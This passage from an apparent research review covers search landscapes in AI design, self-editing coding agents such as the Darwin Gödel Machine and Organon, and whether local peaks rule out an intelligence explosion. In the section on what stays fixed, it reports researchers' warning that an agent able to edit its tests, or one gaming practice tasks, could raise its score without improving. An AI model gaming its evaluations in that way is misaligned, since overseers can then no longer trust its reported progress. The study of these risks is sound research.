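*Architecture-Aware Minimization* (2025), which studied the same small table and another space of about 10^18 designs, found that one small change to an architecture often barely alters its accuracy. In regions of low and medium accuracy, however, neighbouring designs had quite different results. A search may therefore face a more rugged landscape if it starts from a poor architecture than from a good one, and AI developers nearly always start from a good one.

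### Whether improvements add up

Suppose one team finds that a new learning-rate schedule lowers a model's loss by 2 per cent and another finds that a new type of layer lowers it by 1 per cent. To learn whether the gains add up, they have to train four models: the original, one with each change, and one with both. If the combined gain is less than 3 per cent, the changes overlap. If each change hurts alone but the two together help, they can create a second peak, as the manufacturer's three practices did.

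The settings of the small neural network in Pushak and Hoos's study interact strongly. Interactions among six settings at a time account for 17 to 29 per cent of the variation in its loss, while the settings' separate effects account for less than 5 per cent. For XGBoost, separate effects account for 59 per cent. Yet the naive search, which tunes each setting once, did as well on the network as on XGBoost. Strong interactions can leave a local search free to keep improving, provided that they mainly change how much an adjustment helps and seldom make it harmful.

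Another reason, according to Pushak and Hoos, is that in many cases the interactions were strongest among bad configurations. When the most important parts were set correctly, the remaining choices affected one another less.

Still, the University of British Columbia's *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes*, a summary of this research, warns against predicting performance as if settings didn't interact at all. It suggests this is because settings occasionally interact strongly, with one compensating for another. In its example, baking a cake for less time makes up for an oven that is slightly too hot.

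Compensation can create a false peak when steps are too large. Let x be the error in temperature and y the error in time, and suppose that the loss is

L = 10(x + y)² + (x − y)²

This is a single smooth bowl with its bottom at x = 0, y = 0. At x = 1, y = −1, the loss is 4. If each step changes x or y by a whole unit, all four neighbours have a loss of 11 or more, so the baker is stuck. With steps of a tenth of a unit, reducing x to 0.9 lowers the loss to 3.71, and the baker can continue almost to the bottom. The baker was stuck only because the steps were too large. Pushak and Hoos suspected that step size also explained one apparent peak on a three-by-three grid of values.

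These results are about the settings of small models and don't establish whether the gains from twenty separately discovered improvements to large language model training would add up. Testing every pair would take 190 training runs, and testing every combination would take more than a million. In practice, a developer can add the changes one at a time and keep those that still help. This is a local search, so it could stop at a local peak if the landscape is rugged.

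### Cheap tests and larger models

Because full training is expensive, developers usually try a change on a smaller model, with less data or for a shorter time. They then climb the landscape of the small-scale test, which helps only if that test ranks designs in nearly the same order as full training would.

Huang and Li measured the correlation between two such landscapes' rankings of all designs. They also measured the overlap between the best tenth of designs on each landscape, which is the number of designs in both groups divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 60 per cent means that three quarters of the best tenth on one landscape are also in the best tenth on the other.

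| Landscapes compared | Typical rank correlation | Overlap of the best tenths | Share of one best tenth also in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the training data and all of it | above 0.85 | above 60% | above 75% |
| Two different datasets | above 0.65 | about 40% | about 57% |
| XGBoost on its training data and on new data | 0.34 | 7% | 13% |
| Unrelated scores | 0 | 5% | 10% |

On average, 10 of the 200 rounds of training were enough to rank the 15,625 architectures reasonably well. Huang and Li add that some cases deviated a lot, and that the rankings changed considerably between image classification and tasks in biomechanics and physics.

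The XGBoost row shows a worse problem. When designs are scored on their training data, the best ones are hardly more likely than random ones to be among the best on new data, because many have memorized their examples. A searcher could climb steadily to the highest peak and still end up with a poor design. Escaping from local peaks wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the evaluator.

Training on a tenth of the data is a modest reduction compared with the gap between a small experiment and a full-size model, which can differ in computation by a factor of thousands. The best design does change with scale. Developers use scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data, partly to work out how to balance the two for a given amount of computation. Lourie and colleagues also describe μTransfer, a 2021 method for settings such as the learning rate,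 whose best values would otherwise change as a model grows. It rewrites these settings so that their best values stay the same.

The ranking of two designs can change as computation grows. Suppose design A has a loss of 3.0 in a small experiment, and its loss falls by 0.20 each time the computation grows tenfold. Design B starts at 3.1 and falls by 0.25. A is better in the small experiment, the two tie at 100 times the computation, and B is better beyond that. A search that runs only small experiments would therefore reject B.

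The same effect can free a search that is stuck. A design that was a local peak at one scale may no longer be one when a developer can use ten times the computation, since some of the changes the developer rejected earlier may now help. Organizations in Levinthal's model suffered when their landscape shifted, but AI developers choose when to shift theirs and can retest old ideas each time.

### Code

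AI systems now do much of the work on AI by writing code. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. But the idea of a neighbour is least clear for code. In a program of 1,000 characters, replacing one character with any of 99 others gives 99,000 neighbours, and nearly all of them crash or do the same thing as before. A programmer, by contrast, might alter thirty characters in five places to make a single change.

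Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, used a language model to define which algorithms are neighbours. A search program gives the model one or more existing algorithms and asks for a new one. If the model writes algorithm B when shown algorithm A, the two are neighbours. The program runs and scores each new algorithm, and keeps a population of 20 from which it picks the algorithms to show the model next.

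They applied this to six tasks, with up to 2,000 evaluations per run. Four were routing and packing problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. The other two were controlling a simulated car that has to climb a hill and finding a formula for bacterial growth. They describe the landscapes as rugged, with many local peaks, particularly on the routing and packing tasks, where a lot of the peaks were similar in quality.

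The tasks differed in how hard it was to find a good algorithm. On the routing and packing tasks, about 80 per cent of algorithms scored in the top fifth of the range. For the simulated car, most algorithms were poor, a few were excellent and almost none were in between, so there was no gradual slope for a search to follow. For bacterial growth, 98 per cent of algorithms scored far from the best, since a small change to a formula can completely alter its predictions.

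If many peaks are of similar quality, a searcher loses little by stopping at the wrong one. But Liu and colleagues scaled each task's scores between the best and worst algorithms found. A few terrible algorithms stretch that scale and make all the competent ones look alike, even if the differences between them matter in practice.

The evidence for the peaks is also weaker than the evidence for the architectures, and the study doesn't report how many peaks there were. Showing that an algorithm is a peak requires testing all its neighbours, which here are everything the language model might write in response to it. On the travelling salesman task, an algorithm had between 2.2 and 4.8 recorded neighbours on average, depending on the language model. If every algorithm had exactly one parent and no other link, the average would be just under 2. Most algorithms therefore had only a few recorded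 neighbours, and many could look like peaks because the search didn't generate more variations of them. The incomplete maps of bacterial binding sites had the same weakness, but far less severely.

When a language model does the searching, whether an algorithm is on a peak depends on how likely the model is to propose an improvement. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the model's proposals would improve an algorithm. A run that used all 2,000 of its evaluations on that algorithm would miss the improvement 82 per cent of the time, and the algorithm would then look like a peak. With a model that proposed improvements ten times as often, the same run would miss about 14 per cent of the time.

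The landscape therefore depends on the searcher as well as the task. Liu and colleagues compared six language models on the travelling salesman task and found that some produced dense clusters of related algorithms, while others produced more varied ones. The task and scoring were the same for every model, but the steps differed, as they did for Kauffman and Levin's salesman. A language model that becomes better at programming may escape some of its old peaks, but running more of its proposals won't help if they all share a blind spot.

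The six models, which include GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, are also well behind current ones. The ruggedness Liu and colleagues saw depends partly on the models, so newer ones could face a smoother landscape on the same tasks. This experiment can't show how much smoother it might be.

### Limits of small maps

The complete maps all cover design spaces that people drew up in advance. Every design in NASBench-201 repeats a small block with six connections, and researchers chose the five options for each connection because they were known to work. *Architecture-Aware Minimization* notes that the share of high-performing designs is very high on CIFAR-10, the standard set of small images on which White and colleagues counted peaks. No search within that space could reach the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Felin, Kauffman and colleagues made the same objection to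 the NK model. A map can show that the listed designs are easy to search and still leave out the most important one.

The size of the models studied also limits the evidence. Huang and Li included no transformers because of the cost, and the language model that Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 times is tiny by current standards. Smoothness at that size makes smoothness at larger sizes more plausible, but the strong interactions appeared in the neural networks and not in the simpler methods, so ruggedness might instead increase with size. Evidence from the largest systems is scarce because, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders see only what the leading laboratories publish.

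The small maps also don't reflect how few designs frontier developers can test. White and colleagues' climbers looked up about 130 results in a table, without training any models. A laboratory that can afford ten full-size training runs can't test even the 24 neighbours of one design. It has to rely on small experiments and its researchers' understanding to choose which ten to try, and it may stop improving a design long before it runs out of better neighbours.

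## AI agents that edit their own code: where they stall and what frees them

An AI agent that edits its own code can test changes far more cheaply than a laboratory that has to train a model for each one. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that writes its instructions, gives it tools and determines what happens to its answers. The edits change only the scaffold, so testing a new version only requires running it on some tasks. In one system described below, testing a version on 60 tasks cost between $20 and $370.

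### Proof before change

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with a formal description of its code, its hardware and its goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible over its remaining lifetime. It then searches for a proof that switching to a rewrite now will earn more reward than continuing with the old code, and it makes the switch only if it finds one.

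Schmidhuber argued that such a machine can't get stuck on a local peak. Keeping the old code includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so the machine must prove that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. It also counts all future reward and can change any amount of code at once. A mass producer that worked this way could prove that flexible production beats its present design and make all three changes together. It could also prove that buying the new machines first is worth the temporary loss, because the other two changes will follow.

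The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, so the machine will miss some useful rewrites. When it finds no proof, it keeps its present code, and an observer couldn't tell this from being stuck on a peak. The larger obstacle is practical. Proving that an edit will help a coding agent would require a theorem about how a network with billions of weights will behave on tasks that nobody has described formally. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such approaches impractical in real-world settings.

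### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests changes to its code instead of requiring proof that they help. It begins with one coding agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and a fixed procedure uses the parent's test results and code to write an instruction about what to improve. The parent follows the instruction by editing a copy of its own code. The system tests this child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

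The share of tasks solved on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent over 80 rounds. Editing an agent is a programming task, so a version that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

The archive separates this method from local search. The system is more likely to pick an agent as a parent if the agent has a higher score and fewer working children. Suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. A leader that scores 0.50 and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that scores 0.30 and has no children gets a weight of 0.30, so the system picks it six times as often.

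An archive lets a search pass through inferior designs. The mass producer rejected reprogrammable machines because they lowered its fitness. An archive keeps that design available, so a later round can start from it and add the trained workers, and another can add the wider catalogue and reach flexible production. The old design is also still there if none of the others improves on it.

An archive doesn't make wide valleys easy to cross, though. The number of possible designs multiplies with each further change, so if scores in the valley don't show which designs lead out, the archive could fill with hundreds of useless ones before any reached the other side. These systems create at most a few hundred agents per run, so they can cross only narrow valleys unless the language model's edits are much better than random ones.

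### Does the archive help?

The best evidence comes from the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and Zhao's team built. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and the agent couldn't change it. The successor lets the agent change it by combining the part that does the tasks and the part that edits the agent into a single program, called a hyperagent, that can rewrite both parts.

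Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds on two jobs outside programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function, the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking and were tested on a different goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on test tasks.

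| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Full system without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Full system, but the starting agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The system did much worse without the archive, but this is weaker evidence about local peaks than it seems, because in the version without an archive every child replaced its parent, even if it was worse. A hill climber would have kept the better parent. The archive may have helped mainly by protecting good versions from bad edits, which keeping only the best version would also do. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The median run without an archive also scored zero, probably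 because it never fixed this.

An archive guards against bad edits like one that an agent described in its notes from one run. Version 55 judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but accepted too few, and version 64 was more balanced but judged 61 per cent correctly. An edit meant to improve on them produced a version that accepted 94 per cent of papers and judged only about 52 per cent correctly. The agent recorded that it had over-corrected and planned to combine the strengths of the two earlier versions.

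A smaller comparison found no clear benefit from an archive. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) compared a search that always edits the latest version with one that can edit any version in an archive. Each search made ten revisions, and the researchers kept the version that scored best on ten practice tasks. They did this with two families of language models and tested the chosen versions on two benchmarks. The archive search solved five more tasks out of 110 in one of the four comparisons, and one or two fewer tasks in each of the other three. Ten revisions may be too few for an archive to matter, since a search that hasn't stalled has little reason to go back.

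Their own method uses no task scores. Two lines of agents edit themselves for ten generations, guided by records of earlier edits and a general instruction, such as building tools for whatever went wrong. Nothing filters out edits that lower performance on real tasks. Still, the average success of the two final agents was higher than the starting agent's in all six combinations of models and benchmarks, although one gain was only about one percentage point. This resembles the firms in Winter and colleagues' model that kept moving in a roughly correct direction despite losses. It also suggests that the landscape near an unpolished starting agent has few traps, since a search that accepted every edit would otherwise have failed more often.

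### Getting better at improving

An agent that modifies itself can improve the part that proposes edits as well as its performance on tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and having them grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. With the editing part frozen, the evolved hyperagents raised the score from 0 to 0.63 in 50 rounds, while the original one stayed at 0. Transferring only the evolved editing part gave 0.62, and transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 0.10. The evolved editors had written themselves tools for tracking scores and remembering what earlier edits had done.

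The advantage nearly vanished in longer runs. After 200 rounds of self-modification, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience made the search faster but hardly changed the final result. Levinthal and Posen's firms with perfect foresight showed the same pattern. The cause may be different here, because all the runs used the same language model, which may set the limit.

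Letting the editing agent improve gave a smaller benefit in Yang and colleagues' experiments. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs from open-source software projects, their full method solved 86.7 per cent of the jobs with one model family, compared with 83.8 per cent when the original agent made every edit. With the other model family, the figures were 76.2 and 74.6 per cent.

### Discoveries in separate branches

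The agents in an archive form a family tree, and each inherits only from its own ancestors. If one branch invents a good way to search files and another invents a good way to undo mistakes, no agent has both until one branch reinvents the other's tool. Firms in the earlier simulations solved this problem by copying one another, and two systems from 2026 let agents do something similar.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) selects two parent agents at a time and shows each the other's edits, failed attempts and results. It ranks parents by success rate multiplied by the square root of novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of the most similar agents. An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks with a novelty of 0.10 scores 0.16, so it ranks below one that solves 40 per cent with a novelty of 0.20, which scores 0.18.

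The group system reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 per cent for the team's own implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which created the same number of agents. Weng and colleagues traced nine useful tools through both runs. The group system's best agent had eight of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five, because the other four arose in branches that never led to it. Sharing also sped up repairs. An agent with bugs planted in its code took 1.4 rounds on average to fix them with a healthy partner and five rounds alone.

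The comparison changes how parents are chosen as well as what they share, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Both systems also switched to a stronger language model two thirds of the way through, so some of the rise from the starting score of 20 per cent isn't due to self-improvement.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends a system called HGM, which can favor a weaker agent because it judges agents partly by their descendants. Suppose agent A solved 24 of 40 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 100, while agent B solved only 18 of 40 but its descendants solved 70 of 100. HGM will usually build on B. This addresses the weakness that Levinthal and Posen found in selection among firms, where early performance was a poor guide to later performance.

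HGM bases each edit on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two unrelated agents' attempts at the same task. When it compares two agents, the weaker one studies what the stronger one did and adapts the idea to its own program instead of copying the code. Firms can similarly avoid some of the damage of blind copying by testing whether a rival's practice fits them.

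Comparing failed tasks helps narrow down the fault. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor who picks a part at random is right one time in five. If the same fault also made the agent fail another task, and the two tasks share only two parts, an editor who picks between those two is right half the time.

The starting agent solved 50.8 per cent of a Polyglot sample. The results after equal numbers of tests and edits were as follows.

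| Evidence used for edits | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single failures only (HGM) | 77.9% |
| Single failures and comparisons between tasks | 74.6% |
| Single failures and comparisons between agents | 79.7% |
| All three | 93.2% |

Adding either kind of comparison alone changed the score by one or two tasks, in opposite directions, but adding both raised it by about 15 points. If this is right, the two complement each other, as the manufacturer's practices did, and a developer who tried them one at a time might have rejected both. But with about 60 tasks, each score has a sampling error of roughly five points, and Liu and colleagues had the budget for few repeated runs.

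Their theory assumes that each part of the scaffold is either right or wrong regardless of the other parts, so correcting a fault never does harm. This is in effect an NK landscape with K = 0, which has only one peak. The theory therefore covers how fast a climber reaches that peak and doesn't bear on local peaks.

### Plateaus in Organon

Records of where a search stalled and what happened next are more informative about local peaks than final scores. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides such records for 21 tasks, including programming contests, geometry problems and speeding up code for graphics chips. A single agent, also called Organon, directs other agents to write candidate programs, with at most 100 attempts per task. Between batches of attempts it can change how it searches: which candidates it builds on, what instructions and information it gives, and which candidates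 it keeps. It made a median of 11 such changes per task.

On several tasks, the best score didn't improve for a long time.

| Task | Length of plateau | What the agent changed before the next record |
|---|---|---|
| A problem about minimizing a function's overlap with itself | 41 attempts | It showed the programmers the code of the strongest other candidates |
| Placing 11 points in a triangle so that no three form a small triangle | 35 attempts | It gave each extension of an earlier program computing time based on what that program had used |
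| Planning a cleaning route | 20 attempts | It stopped concentrating on the leading candidate, and then a combination of candidates succeeded |
| Packing 26 circles into a square | 17 attempts | It stored the best arrangement as a list of numbers |
| Cutting the cost of moving data between cloud services | From attempt 24 to the end | Nothing produced a new record |

These plateaus don't all look like local peaks. In the circle problem, the best program's result depended on how long it ran, so later programs that started from its code couldn't reproduce the arrangement they were meant to improve. In the triangle problem, the search was apparently short of computing time. Only the plateaus in the overlap and cleaning problems resemble a firm stuck on a low peak, since progress resumed when the search drew on designs other than the best one. On the data-transfer task, three rival systems finished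 within 0.4 per cent of Organon's cost, so there may have been little left to find.

The evidence that the agent's changes ended the plateaus is weaker than the table suggests. Long waits between records are normal. If every attempt were an unrelated random draw, there would be a 42 per cent chance (30/71) that the best of the first 30 was still the record 41 attempts later. With 11 changes in 100 attempts, a plateau of 35 attempts would typically contain three or four changes, and the last one would seem to have ended it. Organon ran only once on each task, and Ahmed and colleagues say that the timing doesn't establish cause.

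Breaking out of a plateau also didn't guarantee the best result. On the triangle problem, Organon finished slightly below two rival systems, which both matched the value of the best construction the researchers used for comparison. Organon did best on all ten programming-contest tasks, with an average 20.5 per cent above the strongest rival's.

Organon's measurements of its own edits are more reliable because they rest on many attempts rather than one. On one contest task, it compared edits of different sizes.

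| Lines changed | Edits | Share that improved the program | Average score relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 18 | 61% | 1.01 |
| 20 to 140 | 61 | 39% | 1.06 |
| More than 140 | 11 | 9% | 0.68 |

Small edits usually helped a little, very large edits usually did damage, and medium-sized edits gained the most on average. Changes of intermediate size also worked best in Kauffman and Levin's study of the traveling salesman problem.

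On another contest task, every large gain from a redesign came from a program smaller than about 27 kilobytes. Longer programs scored higher, so the agent's rule of keeping only the top scorers had deleted the short ones. When the agent noticed this, it began to protect the best short program. On a third task, the agent mistakenly wrote a rule that kept the five weakest candidates. After correcting the rule, it recovered a discarded program that became an ancestor of the eventual winner.

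### How language models search

In all these systems a language model proposes the changes, so its tendencies determine which designs the search is likely to reach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, studied those tendencies by running 15 models in the same search program. The tasks included planning a salesman's route, improving instructions for another model, finding equations that fit data, and packing items into bins. Each model ran twice on each of eight tasks, with 30 rounds of 10 proposals per run, for a total of about 72,000 candidates.

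The models that finished highest made small improvements often, and their proposals gathered in an ever smaller region. Weaker models kept wandering, occasionally making a large gain and then stagnating. On the 60-city route, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B were about equally good at solving the problem in a single attempt, but Gemini's search converged on better routes while Mistral's drifted. Proposing unusual solutions made a new record more likely only when the search was already concentrated in a small region.

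Part of this is true almost by definition, since a search that improves more often will tend to finish higher. But the team also had a model that was poor at refinement make some of the proposals, and results got worse as its share grew, most clearly on the route and bin problems. The setup still somewhat favours refinement, because the search program always built on the best fifth of its candidates and 300 proposals may be too few for a wider search to help. All the models are also well behind current ones.

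Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) show in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* where the same habit fails. They asked three language models to find the lowest point of an unknown function by naming coordinates and receiving the value there, 50 times in all. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a standard method that samples points from a cloud, then shifts and reshapes the cloud based on the results. The functions had two variables, except in the last row.

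| Type of problem | Language model did better | CMA-ES did better |
|---|---|---|
| Random formulas with many low points | 82 | 18 |
| Formulas from physics, with an isolated best point | 40 | 60 |
| Standard test functions, five variables | 13 | 35 |

The figures are averages over the three models. Heading straight for the nearest good low point worked very well where such points were common, but the models committed too early where the best point was isolated. On the physics problems, their guesses explored about 22 per cent of the space, compared with 71 per cent for CMA-ES. In another test, Redko and colleagues gave the models ten random points and asked for the next five. The next guess was always close to the best point so far, even when they told the model to use a method that balances exploring with refining.

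The two studies agree about how language models search, but whether that search works depends on the landscape. A model that refines whatever is best so far is close to Levinthal's local searcher, with larger and better-informed steps. It will do well on the many problems where most peaks are fairly good. On the rest, something outside the model has to send it elsewhere, and an archive does this by giving it a different starting point. Too much exploration also hurts, as a version that forced the models to spread out explored nearly the whole space and did worse than the plain model on most problems.

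Redko and colleagues found another limit when they asked models to write fast code for graphics chips. In a common programming language, the share of programs that ran correctly generally rose as the models received feedback. In a rarer language, that share fell with each round. A model's weights stay the same during the search, so feedback changes its input but not its ability to interpret that input. Agents that edit themselves usually work in Python, which models handle well, and may be worse at changing less familiar parts of an AI system.

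### What stays fixed

None of these systems can change everything that determines its performance.

| System | What the agents can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own scaffold | The model, the tests, the choice of parents, and the procedure that decides what to improve |
| Hyperagents | Their scaffold and the way they edit it | The model, the tests, and the choice of parents in the main experiments |
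| Group-Evolving Agents, Mendel Gödel Machine | Their own scaffold | The model, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and sharing evidence |
| SelfSearch | Their scaffold, including tools and instructions | The model, and the loop that passes messages between it and its tools |
| Organon | The search method, memory, tools, and to some extent which model writes the code | The official score and the number of attempts |

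The fixed model matters most. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but it doesn't teach the model anything that lasts beyond the files the agent writes. A scaffold's effect also depends on the model. With the same starting scaffold, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45 per cent of a SWE-bench sample and the small Qwen model solved 68 per cent. With the scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine had evolved for Qwen, DeepSeek solved 75 per cent and Qwen 78 per cent. A new model therefore changes the scaffold's fitness landscape, much as a larger computing budget can change an architecture's.

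Researchers have good reason to keep the tests fixed, because an agent that could edit them could raise its score without getting better at anything. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents change how the system chooses parents, but they left this out of their main results to isolate the effect of self-modification. They also warn that hiding the final test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the practice ones.

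### What the scores leave out

An agent that improves on one benchmark can get worse on another. HGM gained 27 points on Polyglot, but its evolved agent solved 13.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair jobs, compared with 16.7 per cent for the starting agent. By contrast, the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent improved on SWE-bench Pro too, to 26.7 per cent. Public benchmarks may also overlap with the models' training data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so even a score that carries over to another benchmark can overstate how well an agent would do on new work.

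The starting point also matters. Some of these agents began with almost nothing, and part of their early progress came from learning to answer in the right format, a problem that a team of engineers would have fixed in an afternoon. Weng and colleagues' evolved agent scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, about level with the 71.8 per cent scored by the best human-designed agent they compared it with. A run cost about $13,000, nearly all of it for testing.

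Scores also don't measure the condition of the code. Weng and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing can produce programs that are hard to understand, and Organon's experience with short programs suggests that this can slow the search. A long, tangled program may score well but leave few good edits to make.

An agent can also near a benchmark's maximum score while it still has room to improve. One that solves 93 per cent of about 60 tasks has only about four left to solve. If its score then stops rising, the score doesn't show whether the agent is stuck on a local peak or still getting better at things the benchmark doesn't measure.

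## Does ruggedness rule out an intelligence explosion?

An agent whose score stops rising may have no better design within reach, which matters for predictions of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than any human "could design even better machines", and that an intelligence explosion would follow. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), describes a later version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. If every AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, then some later generation will be superintelligent. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI systems. A rugged landscape could stop this progression, because a system on a local peak has no slightly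 better design next to it.

As an argument against an explosion, the objection needs five premises:

1. AI progress is a search among designs whose parts affect one another.
2. A self-improving system moves by small changes and keeps only those that help.
3. The landscape has many local peaks.
4. The peaks that such a system reaches are too low for an explosion.
5. Becoming more capable doesn't help the system leave them.

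If all five are true, the system stalls before an intelligence explosion. If any is false, ruggedness doesn't rule out an explosion, though something else might.

Yampolskiy comes close to this argument in a single sentence. He suggests that a system may be unable to improve itself with a guarantee of never becoming less intelligent, even temporarily, if the landscape of designs has local maxima. Local maxima threaten the guarantee more than the explosion, since a system that tolerates temporary losses could keep improving. He also summarizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 study of the returns an AI system gets from investing in itself. Yudkowsky named three increasingly steep trajectories "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", and also considered the case where returns are only logarithmic. Long jumps at a constant testing speed give logarithmic returns.

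### Progress that needs no better design

The choices that make up an AI system do interact, as the settings of the small neural network did in Pushak and Hoos's study. But developers can also make progress without finding a better design, by buying more computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. On these figures, computing power doubles a little more than twice a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so the relative contribution of each is uncertain.

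A developer stuck on a local peak can therefore still get a better model by training the same design with more computing power. Yampolskiy doesn't count this as recursive self-improvement, because buying more memory doesn't make a system better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster kind of memory might. Cunningham and colleagues point out that buying more hardware can still create a feedback loop, in which a more capable model earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips train a more capable model. In their equations, this loop can sustain an acceleration even if nobody finds a better algorithm. They expect economic loops like this to be slower than one in which AI improves algorithms, so ruggedness is mainly an obstacle to the faster loop.

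### Whether the steps have to be small

A self-improving system has good reasons to be cautious. When Organon compared very large edits with small ones on the contest task, the very large edits usually did damage. A self-improving system also takes a risk that a firm testing a new machine doesn't, because if an edit makes it worse, the worse version may have to make the next one. Yampolskiy adds that bugs that don't hurt performance are hard to detect and can build up over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. The models in which searchers drift through neutral changes leave out this risk.

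But software is easy to copy. A system with an archive can go back to an earlier version, so a failed experiment in a secure test environment uses little more than computing time. *Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes* (2016) notes that an agent that sometimes goes downhill by mistake may see higher peaks from there.

A developer can also run thousands of copies, each testing a different large change. If the changes are random, this helps less than one might expect, because the number of improvements under the long-jump law hardly depends on population size. Still, a system doesn't have to take small steps. Small steps make sense when tests are expensive and large edits usually fail, but both conditions could change.

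### How many peaks, and how high

The best argument for many peaks is Kauffman and Levin's result that, on uncorrelated landscapes, the number of peaks rises almost exponentially with the size of the design for any small, fixed step size. But researchers who tested every combination in some sets of AI settings and architectures found few peaks, although those sets were small and included only options that people had already listed.

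Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, prove that when K grows in proportion to N, there are exponentially many nearly optimal designs that have no more in common than random ones. They also prove that paths that stay among the fittest designs become impossible as fitness approaches the maximum. But if each choice depends on a small enough share of the others, a path that keeps to a given lower level very probably exists. An explosion therefore wouldn't have to find the single best design, but a system that has already climbed very high might be able to reach another excellent design only through worse ones.

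Whether the peaks are too low depends partly on how the system grows. According to *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020), climbers with 20 choices ended significantly lower than climbers with 100 when K was above 6. The same amount of interaction does less harm in a larger design, so a system can grow without running into the complexity catastrophe.

It is also unclear what "too low" means. Fitness in the NK model can't exceed 1, but nobody knows what value would correspond to an explosion. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. He adds that an ascent may stall before reaching any of them because of limitations in the AI that started it. This resembles Levinthal's result that an organization's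 founding form limits which peaks it can reach.

Yampolskiy's "convergence theory" is that all self-improving systems that aim for superintelligence will end up with the same architecture, whatever they started from. This is plausible if there is one best design and every system can reach it. On a rugged landscape, however, systems with different starting points could end up with different designs, some much better than others. Yampolskiy offers the theory as a thought experiment and notes that systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit or if several designs are equally good.

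Progress can also stall on a landscape with a single peak. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only one part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing needed falls from 1 to 0.55. Even if that process needed no computing at all, the total would still be 0.5, so efficiency can at most double. Similarly, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. From outside, either limit would look the same as a local peak. The first limit would disappear if AI began to improve the other process, but no search can get past the chip's capacity.

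### A takeoff simulated on an NK landscape

The fifth premise, that capability doesn't help a system leave a peak, matters most, because the other obstacles matter much less if a more capable system can get around them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated something close to this premise. His agents search NK landscapes with 100 choices and K of 2, 4 or 6. They test one change at a time and keep it if fitness rises. Some changes become available only after others have succeeded, just as one discovery can make another possible. In the harder scenarios, nine out of ten changes in the pool are decoys that have no effect.

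Intelligence in this model is the probability β that an agent picks the best available change instead of a random one. If a share r of the available changes would help, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r

If 5 per cent of the changes would help, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in about 90 per cent of its tests and one with β = 0.1 in 14.5 per cent, so the more intelligent agent is about six times as fast. As useful changes become rarer, its advantage approaches a factor of nine (0.9/0.1) but never exceeds it.

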